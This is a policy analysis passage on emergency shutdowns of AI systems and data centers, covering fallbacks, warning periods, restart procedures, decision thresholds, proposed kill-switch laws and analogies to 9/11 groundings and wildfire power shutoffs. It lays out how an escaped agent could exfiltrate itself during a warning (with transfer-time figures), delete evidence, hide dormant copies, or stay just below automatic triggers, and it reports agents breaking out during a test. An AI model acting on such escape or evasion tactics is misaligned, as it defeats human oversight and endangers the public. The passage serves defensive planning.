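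Some tasks cannot stop safely even for a few seconds. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025), an international research agenda, says shutdowns are difficult partly because critical tasks such as driving need to be passed to specialized safety systems. If a person took ten seconds to take over a car traveling at 108 kilometers an hour, the car would travel 300 meters with nobody in control.

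Self-driving cars generally carry their own chips, so, like medical scanners, they would be at risk only from a licensing scheme that covered them. Under such a scheme, each car would need a separate controller to slow it and pull it over as soon as the main system stopped sending a regular signal. A bank's payment system could apply simple rules whenever the AI model failed to respond in time. Both fallbacks would start automatically, so neither would depend on anyone sending a warning. For larger systems, the agenda lists how to isolate compromised parts while keeping critical functions running as an open research question.

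### Warning users before a halt

Even a short warning would help a hospital. In five minutes, staff could finish analyzing the current scan, print a list of urgent patients and call in another radiologist. With an hour, they could also postpone routine appointments. The first few minutes are probably the most valuable, because they let staff save work and switch to manual procedures.

An agent that learned of the halt could use the same minutes to copy itself. The table shows how long it would need to send a one-terabyte model out of the building at different connection speeds.

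| Outgoing connection | Time to copy the model |
|---|---|
| 100 gigabits per second | 80 seconds |
| 10 gigabits per second | 13 minutes |
| 1 gigabit per second | 2.2 hours |
| 0.1 gigabits per second | 22 hours |

During a ten-minute warning, the agent could send seven copies at 100 gigabits a second, but less than a tenth of one at 1 gigabit a second. The operator could therefore limit the building's outgoing traffic to the lower rate before warning anyone. Dictation and card payments send very little data, and a radiologist could still download a 500-megabyte scan in about four seconds if nothing else was using the connection. But many other customers would find their services slow or unusable. The operator would need to install and test the limit beforehand, on equipment the agent could not control.

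A traffic limit protects only against copying the whole model. The agent might instead send out a few megabytes of instructions and stolen passwords, then continue with a different model elsewhere. It could also spend the warning period deleting evidence or speeding up its attack. A copy of the model might already be outside the network.

Suppose a ten-minute warning would spare essential users 2 units of harm but raise the chance that the agent escapes by five percentage points. The warning would be worthwhile only if an escape would do less than 40 units of harm. If the traffic limit cut the added risk to half a percentage point, the threshold would rise to 400 units.

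An operator can give some users more warning than others. In the invented building, it could disconnect the software firm's 40 servers with no notice and immediately limit traffic from the rest. It could then halt the other customers' 800 servers after two minutes, and the hospital's and the bank's servers after fifteen. This plan works only if the agent has not reached the machines that stop last. The operator should give the warning by telephone, because an agent that had broken into the hospital's network could read an email.

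The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026), a bill introduced in the US House of Representatives in July, would require companies under a shutdown order to notify users "as soon as practicable". It does not require notice before the halt, so hospitals should plan to receive no warning.

Rehearsing a shutdown can partly make up for having no warning of one. Some US health systems now decide how to switch off an AI tool before they start using it, as Bruce (2026) reports in *The AI ‘kill switch’ is becoming a design requirement at health systems*. Josephson recommends testing fallback procedures with the people who deliver care. A hospital could turn off its image-sorting software for an hour on a quiet morning and measure how long urgent scans wait. It might find that the backup password has expired or that only one person knows the manual procedure. After its blackout, Texas required at least one power-cut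 drill each summer and each winter.

Drills could also make warnings less useful to an agent. If a data center held an unannounced drill every month and a real halt occurred once in ten years, 120 of every 121 warnings would be false. The agent would have to either flee at every warning and expose itself during a drill, or wait and still be there when the real halt came. This works only if the agent can't read the drill schedule or tell a drill from a real halt, so drills would have to interrupt some customers.

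### Restarting

A halted accelerator should not simply go back to work when the danger seems to have passed. A copy of the agent may be waiting on the server's disk, or the agent may have left itself a way back in. For each server, investigators and the operator would need to:

1. Copy the disk, and the memory if it has survived, to preserve evidence.
2. Erase the disk and reinstall the software from a copy stored offline.
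3. Check that the firmware on the server and its accelerators is genuine.
4. Replace every password and key that the agent could have read.
5. Run the server without an internet connection and watch for unexpected activity before reconnecting it.

Suppose checking a server takes two hours, and the operator has to check all 1,000 servers in the building after a four-hour halt. Staff begin when the halt ends, check the hospital's servers first and the bank's next, and return each server to use once they have checked it.

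| Servers checked at once | Hospital fully back after | Bank fully back after | Everyone back after | Server-hours lost during recovery |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 12 hours | 32 hours | 200 hours | 101,000 |
| 50 | 4 hours | 8 hours | 40 hours | 21,000 |
| 200 | 2 hours | 2 hours | 10 hours | 6,000 |

The halt itself causes 4,000 server-hours of downtime. The recovery causes 25 times as much if staff check ten servers at a time, and still more than the halt if they check 200 at a time. With ten checked at a time, the hospital's machines would be out of use for an average of 7 hours after the halt if staff checked them first, but 101 hours if staff checked servers in random order.

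Software that reinstalls hundreds of servers at once would save most of this time, but if the agent had taken over that software, it could put itself back on every machine. The operator therefore needs a separate, protected copy of the software, and enough staff and network capacity to use it. Staff can also begin checks while the halt is still in force.

In past outages, full recovery has also taken much longer than the original fix. ERCOT ordered the restoration of all remaining customers just before midnight on February 17, 2021, but did not return to normal operations until almost 35 hours later. Some customers had to wait for repairs to ice damage, and others needed manual reconnection. The AWS outage of October 2025 continued for hours after engineers restored the failed database.

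Hospitals should have high priority, but some less obvious users may need higher priority. Investigators may need accelerators to search the agent's records, as Hugging Face's investigators did. A licensing service must be running before it can renew anyone's license, so it should not depend on the chips it controls.

A restart order fixed in advance may not suit the emergency. *Tex. Utils. Code Section 38.074* (2021) gives utilities some discretion over which critical gas facilities get power back first. A data center operator would need similar discretion, for instance to restart a bank's services before a hospital's if the hospital's storage was still under investigation.

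Someone also has to decide when the restart can begin, and the *AI Kill Switch Act* sets no test for when an order should end. A company would have 48 hours to ask the Secretary of Homeland Security to reconsider an order, and the Secretary would have five days to decide. The order would stay in force in the meantime, and the request would fail if the Secretary didn't decide by the deadline. A hospital that depended on a wrongly halted model could therefore wait a week even if the company's request succeeded.

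Investigators could take even longer to be certain that no copy remains, as OpenAI's late discovery of an overlooked checkpoint suggests. Restarting low-risk programs first would avoid keeping everyone offline that long. The hospital's scan reader, for example, could restart on clean, isolated machines while general-purpose agents stayed off.

The operator should then add users gradually, because they will all return with a backlog. In the Phoenix trial, the utilities similarly required the cluster to stay below its earlier power use after each cut, so that delayed jobs would not cause a new surge.

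## Whether decision-makers would order a broad halt

Preparation makes a halt less disruptive, but someone still has to order one. That person will usually have to decide before anyone knows whether the emergency is real, and a broad halt would immediately harm people who had nothing to do with the emergency.

### When a halt is worth its cost

Let *p* be the probability that the emergency is real, *H* the harm that a halt would avert if it is, and *C* the cost of the halt, including the restart. A halt is worthwhile when *p* × *H* is greater than *C*, so *p* must be greater than *C*/*H*. The table uses an invented figure of $100 billion for *H*.

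| Cost of the halt | Lowest probability that justifies it |
|---|---|
| $1 million | 0.001% |
| $100 million | 0.1% |
| $1 billion | 1% |
| $10 billion | 10% |

If officials followed this rule and ordered a halt costing $10 billion every time the probability reached 11%, about nine in ten halts would be false alarms, but each would still have been the right decision.

If a halt might miss some copies, an emergency must be more likely to justify ordering it. Suppose an emergency would do $100 billion of harm, and a halt costing $10 billion has an even chance of catching every copy. In an emergency, the halt would avert $50 billion of harm on average, so the probability of an emergency would have to be at least 20% for the halt to be worth its cost.

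A cheap narrow stop also makes a broad halt harder to justify. Suppose an emergency would do $100 billion of harm, which a $1 million narrow stop would prevent 80% of the time and a $10 billion broad halt 95% of the time. An official who could order only the broad halt should do so if the probability that the emergency is real is above 10.5%. If the narrow stop is also available, choosing the broad halt instead costs almost $10 billion more and raises the chance of preventing the harm by 15 percentage points, which is worth $15 billion if the emergency is real. The broad halt then makes sense only if that probability is above 67%.

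Officials can also wait for better evidence. Suppose a six-hour investigation would settle whether the emergency is real, but the harm a halt could avert would fall from $100 billion to $40 billion in the meantime. If the halt costs $10 billion, waiting is better when the probability of a real emergency is below about 14%. For a stop that costs $1 million, waiting is better only below 0.0017%, so an official with a narrow switch should almost always use it first and investigate afterward.

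Waiting too long to order a halt could leave only worse options. *Evaluating Select Global Technical Options for Countering a Rogue AI*, a 2025 RAND paper by Michael Vermeer, considers three ways to fight an AI system that has already spread around the world. The first is to explode nuclear weapons high in the atmosphere so that the electromagnetic pulse damages electronics below. This would also damage power grids, and other nuclear states might mistake the launches for an attack. The second is to shut down the global internet. This would be hard because its networks route around failures, and it would also cut off hospitals and banks. The third is to release another AI to hunt the first or compete with it for computers, but people might lose control of that one too. Vermeer concludes that existing tools might not work against such a system.

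An early halt is more valuable because these options might otherwise be needed later. If failing to act now created a 20% chance of an internet shutdown, at an assumed cost of $500 billion, an early halt would avert another $100 billion in expected harm. The threshold for a $10 billion halt would then fall from 10% to 5%.

### What the decision costs the person who makes it

An official who orders a halt bears little of the harm it causes and gets little of the benefit, but may take most of the blame. If a false alarm and a missed emergency would damage the official's career equally, the best choice for that career is to wait until an emergency is more than 50% likely, whether the halt would avert $1 billion of harm or $100 billion.

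A successful halt can also look like a false alarm, because people see the delayed scans and lost sales but not the attack it prevented. If the public blamed the official for half of the halts that prevented a disaster, the threshold would rise to 67%. Evidence from the halted machines could reduce this problem, which is another reason to preserve their memory.

Blame can also lower the threshold for ordering a halt. If missing an emergency would hurt an official ten times as much as raising a false alarm, the threshold falls to 9%. Narrow halts probably have a low threshold, because few people notice when four servers stop by mistake.

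Companies have similar worries, since a cloud provider that halts a customer's machines on its own judgment may be sued for breach of contract. A government order would usually give it a better defense, so its lawyers might advise waiting for one. Officials might prefer the company to act voluntarily so that they don't have to defend the decision. If each waits for the other, an agent could have hours more to act.

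A company or government loses more from a halt when its rivals keep operating. When one company withdraws a model, its customers can move to a competitor the same day and may not come back. A government that stopped its country's accelerators for a week would give foreign developers a week's lead, and it might have no way to check whether other governments had kept a promise to stop theirs.

The cost of a halt will also grow as people depend more on AI. Suppose a week-long national halt costs $1 billion this year and the figure doubles annually. In three years it would cost $8 billion, and if the harm averted stayed at $100 billion, the threshold would rise from 1% to 8%. But more capable systems could probably do more harm, so the threshold rises only if the cost of a halt grows faster than the harm it would avert.

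### What three proposals would let officials stop

Legislators have proposed shutdown powers that vary widely in scope. The *AI Kill Switch Act*, now before the US House of Representatives, would apply to companies that offer large AI systems. In the UK Parliament, *Amendment NC12 to Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill* (2026) would apply to data centers. California's 2024 bill SB 1047 would have required shutdown capabilities from both developers and the operators of large clusters.

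| Proposal | What it could stop | Who would decide | When | Status in December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI Kill Switch Act | A company's AI system, or one account's access to it | Secretary of Homeland Security | After a listed type of incident has occurred | Introduced in July 2026; not law |
| Amendment NC12 | A whole data center, or AI systems in it | Secretary of State | When an AI-related security breach poses a "catastrophic risk" | Not law; the government opposes such a power |
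| SB 1047 | A developer's large model, or a customer's share of a cluster | The developer or cluster operator | Under conditions in the developer's own safety plan | Governor vetoed it in September 2024 |

The American bill contains the most detail about limited stops. Companies would have to be able to suspend one account or user as well as the whole system. The Secretary would also have to consider requiring graduated measures, such as slowing a model, disabling one of its capabilities, or moving the work that depends on it to a backup system or an earlier version. The Secretary could still decide not to require them.

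The bill also gives limited protection against collateral damage from an emergency order. The Secretary must consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure when writing the general rules, but the bill does not repeat that duty for emergency orders. An order must be proportionate to "the nature and immediacy" of the incident, but this does not require weighing whether the order would do more harm than good. A very serious incident could justify a very broad order under that wording, even if a narrower one would work almost as well.

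The Secretary could give an order only after deciding that an incident had occurred. The listed incidents include an AI system interfering with a shutdown instruction, hiding its actions from a monitor, and pursuing a goal its developer did not intend. These could all happen before anyone is hurt. Another trigger, unintended conduct that kills at least ten people or does $100 million of damage, would often come too late to prevent much of the harm.

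In *REPS LIEU AND MORAN INTRODUCE BILL TO REQUIRE KILL SWITCH* (2026), Ted Lieu's office presents the bill as a response to two events of that summer, the break-in at Hugging Face and the government's order against two Anthropic models. The bill may not cover either. It excludes incidents during "structured testing", and in the Hugging Face case, OpenAI's agents were taking a test when they broke out. The government could argue that the test ended when the agents left its controlled environment. The concern about Anthropic's models was their skill at hacking, and the bill's list of incidents does not include a skill that nobody has yet misused.

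The bill covers a company only if it offers its AI system to others and earns at least $500 million a year from it, and if the system took more than $100 million of computing to develop. In the invented data center, the software firm runs its own copy of a model on rented servers. Unless the firm is much larger than it seems, the Secretary could not order it to stop those servers. The bill does not mention data center operators, who could stop them.

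A company that defied an order would risk a fine of up to $20 million a day, about 11% of Anthropic's average daily revenue in the third quarter of 2026. The Attorney General could also go to court, which would probably matter more to a company of that size. A company that obeyed an order would have 60 days to ask a federal appeals court to review it. The bill provides no similar right for hospitals or other customers who lost the service.

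SB 1047 came closer to requiring someone to weigh collateral damage at the moment of a halt, since a developer carrying out a "full shutdown" would have had to consider the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. The bill would also have required operators of large computing clusters to be able to shut down the resources a particular customer was using to train or run models, a much smaller unit than the whole cluster. Governor Gavin Newsom objected mainly that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models regardless of whether people used them in risky settings. In 2025, California enacted SB 53, a narrower law on frontier AI without a shutdown requirement.

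### Britain's amendment and its government's refusal

Alex Sobel, a Labour member of Parliament, proposed Amendment NC12 after working on it with the campaign group ControlAI. ControlAI's *UK AI Kill Switch Amendment* describes the proposal as a last resort. It would let the government write regulations giving a minister the power to shut down data centers, or only the AI systems in them. The minister would need reasonable grounds to believe that someone or something has compromised a computer network, that an AI system caused or contributed to this, and that the result is a catastrophic risk.

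The definition of catastrophic risk includes a reasonable likelihood of large-scale disruption to essential services. Shutting down a large data center could cause that kind of disruption, but the amendment does not require the minister to compare the disruption from a shutdown with the disruption it is meant to prevent, or to try a narrower option first. The minister would have to report to Parliament within seven days, so public scrutiny would come after most of the damage.

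The amendment may also miss some dangerous systems. It covers AI that a data center makes available to a substantial number of people in the UK or to providers of essential services. The software firm's agent works only for the firm, so a lawyer could argue that the power did not apply to it, even if it harmed hospitals.

MPs debated the bill on June 16, 2026. They voted on three amendments that day, including two on foreign technology and foreign powers (Valerie Vaz MP, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). The idea of a shutdown power came up again in September, when peers called for one (Kelly, *An AI kill switch ‘only solves half the problem’ with national security*, 2026).

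The UK government rejected the idea of an AI "kill switch" on September 11. The Cabinet Office said the UK "cannot simply turn AI off", and that blocking access to models there would not "prevent them being developed or misused elsewhere". Slashdot's *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI* (2026) quotes this explanation from the BBC. It also quotes Daniel Kokotajlo, a former OpenAI researcher, who agreed that switching off access "will do little to protect you" from systems built in the United States.

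Officials argued that a shutdown would avert little harm because its coverage would be limited. That argument applies however much harm the shutdown itself would do. The government's published explanation does not mention harm to hospitals, banks or anyone else, so it is weak evidence that collateral damage deters governments.

Their argument works well against blocking a foreign model, because people abroad could still use that model to attack Britain. It works less well against shutting down a London data center where an escaped agent is running. A British order could stop that copy, which might be worthwhile even if other copies existed. A week earlier, *UK providers face wider reporting under cyber bill* (Howse, 2026) had reported that ministers were exploring ways to restrict access to AI systems that threatened national security. The same argument would count against that power, because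 such systems would also remain available elsewhere.

The government put forward its own amendment on October 19. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* describes its purpose as learning how AI security incidents happen and preventing them from recurring. Smith (2026), in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms*, objects that it would give ministers wide discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world and make them test their models. Smith adds that Britain depends on American and Chinese models, and cites research finding that developers delayed or withheld 7% of model releases in the UK compared with the US. A country that depends on foreign models may fear losing access to them merely by adopting a shutdown power.

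On November 24, MPs were still voting on House of Lords changes to the Cyber Security and Resilience Bill, according to *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (Ayes and Noes, 2026). Six days later, the government restated its intention to pass the bill. The measures it listed in *We need to draw a line in the sand* (Prime Minister's Office, 2026) include faster reporting of serious attacks and tougher fines, but no power to shut down AI systems or data centers.

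### The June 2026 order against two Claude models

The US government has already ordered a company to withdraw AI models from some users. Its June 12 order covered only foreign nationals' use of Fable 5 and Mythos 5, but Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality, so everyone lost access to both models. In most of the world, the loss lasted 19 days.

The law that officials used may explain the order's odd scope. Lieu's office complains that the Commerce Department "had to awkwardly use an export law". Export controls are meant to keep technology from foreigners, so they work well for excluding people by nationality but poorly for restricting, for example, only a model's most dangerous hacking abilities. An official reading the order might have expected American hospitals and banks to keep the models. An order can therefore look much less disruptive on paper than the halt it causes,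 unless the official first asks the company what it can shut off separately.

The order also affected people who had no vote in the country that issued it. Four days later, in a June debate, Chi Onwurah, who chairs the House of Commons science committee, cited it as a reason for Britain to worry about relying on American technology (Hansard, *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*, 2026). Officials who count only the harm to their own citizens will underestimate the total harm of halting a service used worldwide.

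This case is good evidence that a government will act quickly against particular models from one company. Most customers could switch to another model, and the accelerators stayed available for other work. It is much weaker evidence about whether the same officials would halt a data center or a region, whose customers would have no such alternative. The danger was also different, because officials worried about what people might do with the models, and no copy was known to have escaped.

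### Grounding every plane in the country

On September 11, 2001, US officials halted air traffic as broadly as their authority allowed. Hijackers had flown two airliners into the World Trade Center by 9:03 a.m., and officials didn't know how many other planes they controlled. At about 9:25, the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) barred takeoffs nationwide. At 9:42, the FAA's operations manager, Ben Sliney, learned that a plane had hit the Pentagon and ordered every aircraft in the country to land at the nearest airport.

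Nobody had ordered all aircraft to land before September 11, 2001. The 9/11 Commission's 2004 report found that about 4,500 aircraft then landed without incident. Commercial flights did not begin to return until September 13. The order did not prevent any attack that investigators know of, since the fourth hijacked plane crashed in Pennsylvania at 10:03 after its passengers fought back. The order was still reasonable at 9:42, when any of those planes might have been another weapon.

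The case is partly encouraging because it shows that officials can order an extremely expensive halt within minutes, even when they do not know which targets are dangerous. But these officials had already watched two planes hit buildings, so they had no doubt that the emergency was real. An AI emergency might begin with an odd log entry, and if officials waited for proof as clear as the burning towers, a halt could come too late to do much good.

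The grounding also made any plane that stayed in the air easier to find on radar as ordinary planes landed. Stopping declared servers would not make an agent on an undeclared server easier to find, and the agent could go dormant until the declared servers restarted. Pilots also practice diverting to other airports, and the FAA's controllers were already in contact with nearly every airliner. No authority has comparable contact with the world's data centers.

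### How California narrowed its power shutoffs

Electric utilities in California sometimes cut power before a windstorm so that their lines cannot start a wildfire. These "public safety power shutoffs" resemble a precautionary halt of accelerators. Utilities know that a fire is more likely than usual but not which of thousands of lines might start it, so they cut power to everyone on those lines.

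Pacific Gas and Electric (PG&E), California's largest utility, planned a power shutoff in November 2018 and warned customers for two days, then called it off because the weather did not meet its criteria. On November 8, one of its lines started the Camp Fire, which killed 85 people. PG&E had a problem with coverage as well as with its threshold. The planned shutoff would not have prevented the fire, because the plan did not include high-voltage transmission lines like the one that failed.

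PG&E used shutoffs much more freely the following year, and in October 2019 it cut power to over 700,000 homes and businesses at once. Liability pushed it toward shutoffs. California courts can make a utility pay for a fire that its equipment starts even if the utility was not careless, and such claims had driven PG&E into bankruptcy. It faced much less risk from customers who lost power. In 2023, the state's Supreme Court blocked a lawsuit that sought $2.5 billion for the 2019 outages. State regulators found in 2021 that the large utilities had not properly weighed the harm to the public before shutting off the power.

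PG&E then added hundreds of remote switches that divide its lines into shorter sections, and more weather stations to show which sections were at risk. Counting repeat outages, its shutoffs affected about 2 million customer accounts in 2019, about 650,000 in 2020 and about 80,000 in 2021. The new equipment explains only part of this drop, because the weather also differed from year to year.

The case supports the idea that better switches can reduce the harm of a precautionary halt without ending its use. But an AI agent might respond to a halt by looking for servers that are still running, whereas wind does not respond to a power shutoff. Utilities also practice every dry season and can compare their forecasts with the damage they find on the lines, while officials might order a broad halt of accelerators once in a career.

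### Making a timely decision more likely

Officials could agree before an emergency on what evidence would trigger each kind of halt. This would save time and shift some of the blame from a person to a rule. *Strengthening Emergency Preparedness and Response for AI Loss of Control Incidents*, a 2025 RAND study, recommends settling escalation procedures before they are needed. A single credible report could be enough to disconnect one customer, while halting a region might require two agencies to agree that an AI system is out of control.

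US stock exchanges have used automatic triggers for decades. When the main share index falls 7% in a day, trading stops for 15 minutes, as happened four times in March 2020. The stop is short, everyone knows the rule, and no official has to take responsibility for ordering it. China introduced a similar system in January 2016 and suspended it after four trading days because investors had rushed to sell before the trigger closed the market, which made the fall worse.

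An agent that knew the trigger might also keep its activity just below the threshold, or copy itself elsewhere as it neared the threshold. A hostile government might fake the evidence to shut down a rival's data centers. Keeping the exact threshold secret would reduce both risks but make it harder for the public to tell whether officials had followed the rule. A sensible compromise would let the trigger start only a narrow, temporary stop and let people decide whether to order a broad halt.

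Compensation would make a halt easier for customers to accept. Eleven days after the September 11, 2001 attacks, the US government promised airlines $5 billion for losses from the grounding of flights and its aftermath, and up to $10 billion in loan guarantees. A promise made before an emergency would speed up a decision more, because data center operators would already know when ordered to halt that obeying would not ruin them.

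The compensation in Amendment NC12 would not quite do this. The High Court could order payment after the government used its enforcement powers, for example by closing a building because the operator had broken the regulations or seemed about to. The amendment gives no such claim to an operator that obeyed a shutdown order immediately. It also offers nothing to the operator's customers, so a hospital would have to rely on its contract with the operator.

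If a compensation scheme paid everyone, companies might spend less on preventing an escape, so the scheme should exclude whoever caused the emergency. Compensation would also come out of the government's own budget, which would discourage careless orders but could lead a finance ministry to oppose halts that are worth their cost. One solution is to pay from a fund that AI companies build up in advance, as banks do for deposit insurance.

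Drills would help decision-makers as well as the hospitals that practice their manual procedures. A minister who has taken part in one will know whom to call, how long a shutdown takes and roughly how much harm it does. NC12 would require data centers to hold regular exercises and install secure communication channels for receiving an order. But a drill that interrupts no services will lead officials to underestimate the harm, and one that does interrupt them may cause the anger that makes officials reluctant to order a real halt.

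If accelerator licenses expired unless an authority renewed them, a halt would happen without officials having to order it. This could help if officials were deadlocked over whether a danger was real, but it could also halt accelerators when there was no danger. US government funding works in a similar way. In the autumn of 2025, many federal services stopped for 43 days because Congress could not agree on a budget, even though nobody had decided that stopping them was worth the disruption.

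An authority would probably automate renewals to prevent such accidents. In an emergency, someone would then have to stop the renewals, and would fear blame as much as an official who had to order a halt. Expiring licenses therefore help much more with reaching hidden chips than with the political decision to stop them.

### When a halt is too easy to order

Decision-makers are more likely to act in time with a narrow switch because using it by mistake does little harm. For the same reason, they will use it more often. In 2021, PG&E began setting some power lines to shut off automatically within a tenth of a second when a branch or other object touched them. These shutoffs prevent many fires, and each one affects far fewer people than a planned shutoff. But they come without warning, and there were more than 2,000 in 2022.

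Frequent use can still be worthwhile. If officials ordered a $1 million stop every week, the stops would cost $52 million a year, and averting one $100 billion disaster in 1,900 years would pay for them. But the cost could fall unevenly. If the same small cloud company lost its servers every month, it could go out of business while everyone else benefited.

The decision rule is also easy to abuse. Outsiders usually cannot check an official's estimate of the probability, and if the official claims that $100 billion is at stake, the rule will justify a $1 million stop on almost no evidence. An official could use that argument to switch off a newspaper, an opposition party or a foreign company. A broad halt is harder to misuse this way because it also hurts the official's supporters.

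British MPs raised this danger in the debate that included NC12. The chair of the committee on national security strategy warned that Norway and Denmark had found kill switches in hundreds of buses imported from China. Onwurah feared similar control over connected devices in transport and finance. Neither was talking about accelerators, but a government worried about foreign kill switches in its buses is unlikely to welcome even a precise one in its data centers.

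Giving companies the right to appeal is a weak safeguard if the order stays in force for the week or more that an appeal takes. A stronger safeguard would make each order expire, perhaps after three days, unless the official showed a judge new evidence from the halted machines. The official could still act within minutes on a small probability of an emergency, but would need a better reason to keep a hospital's servers off for a month.
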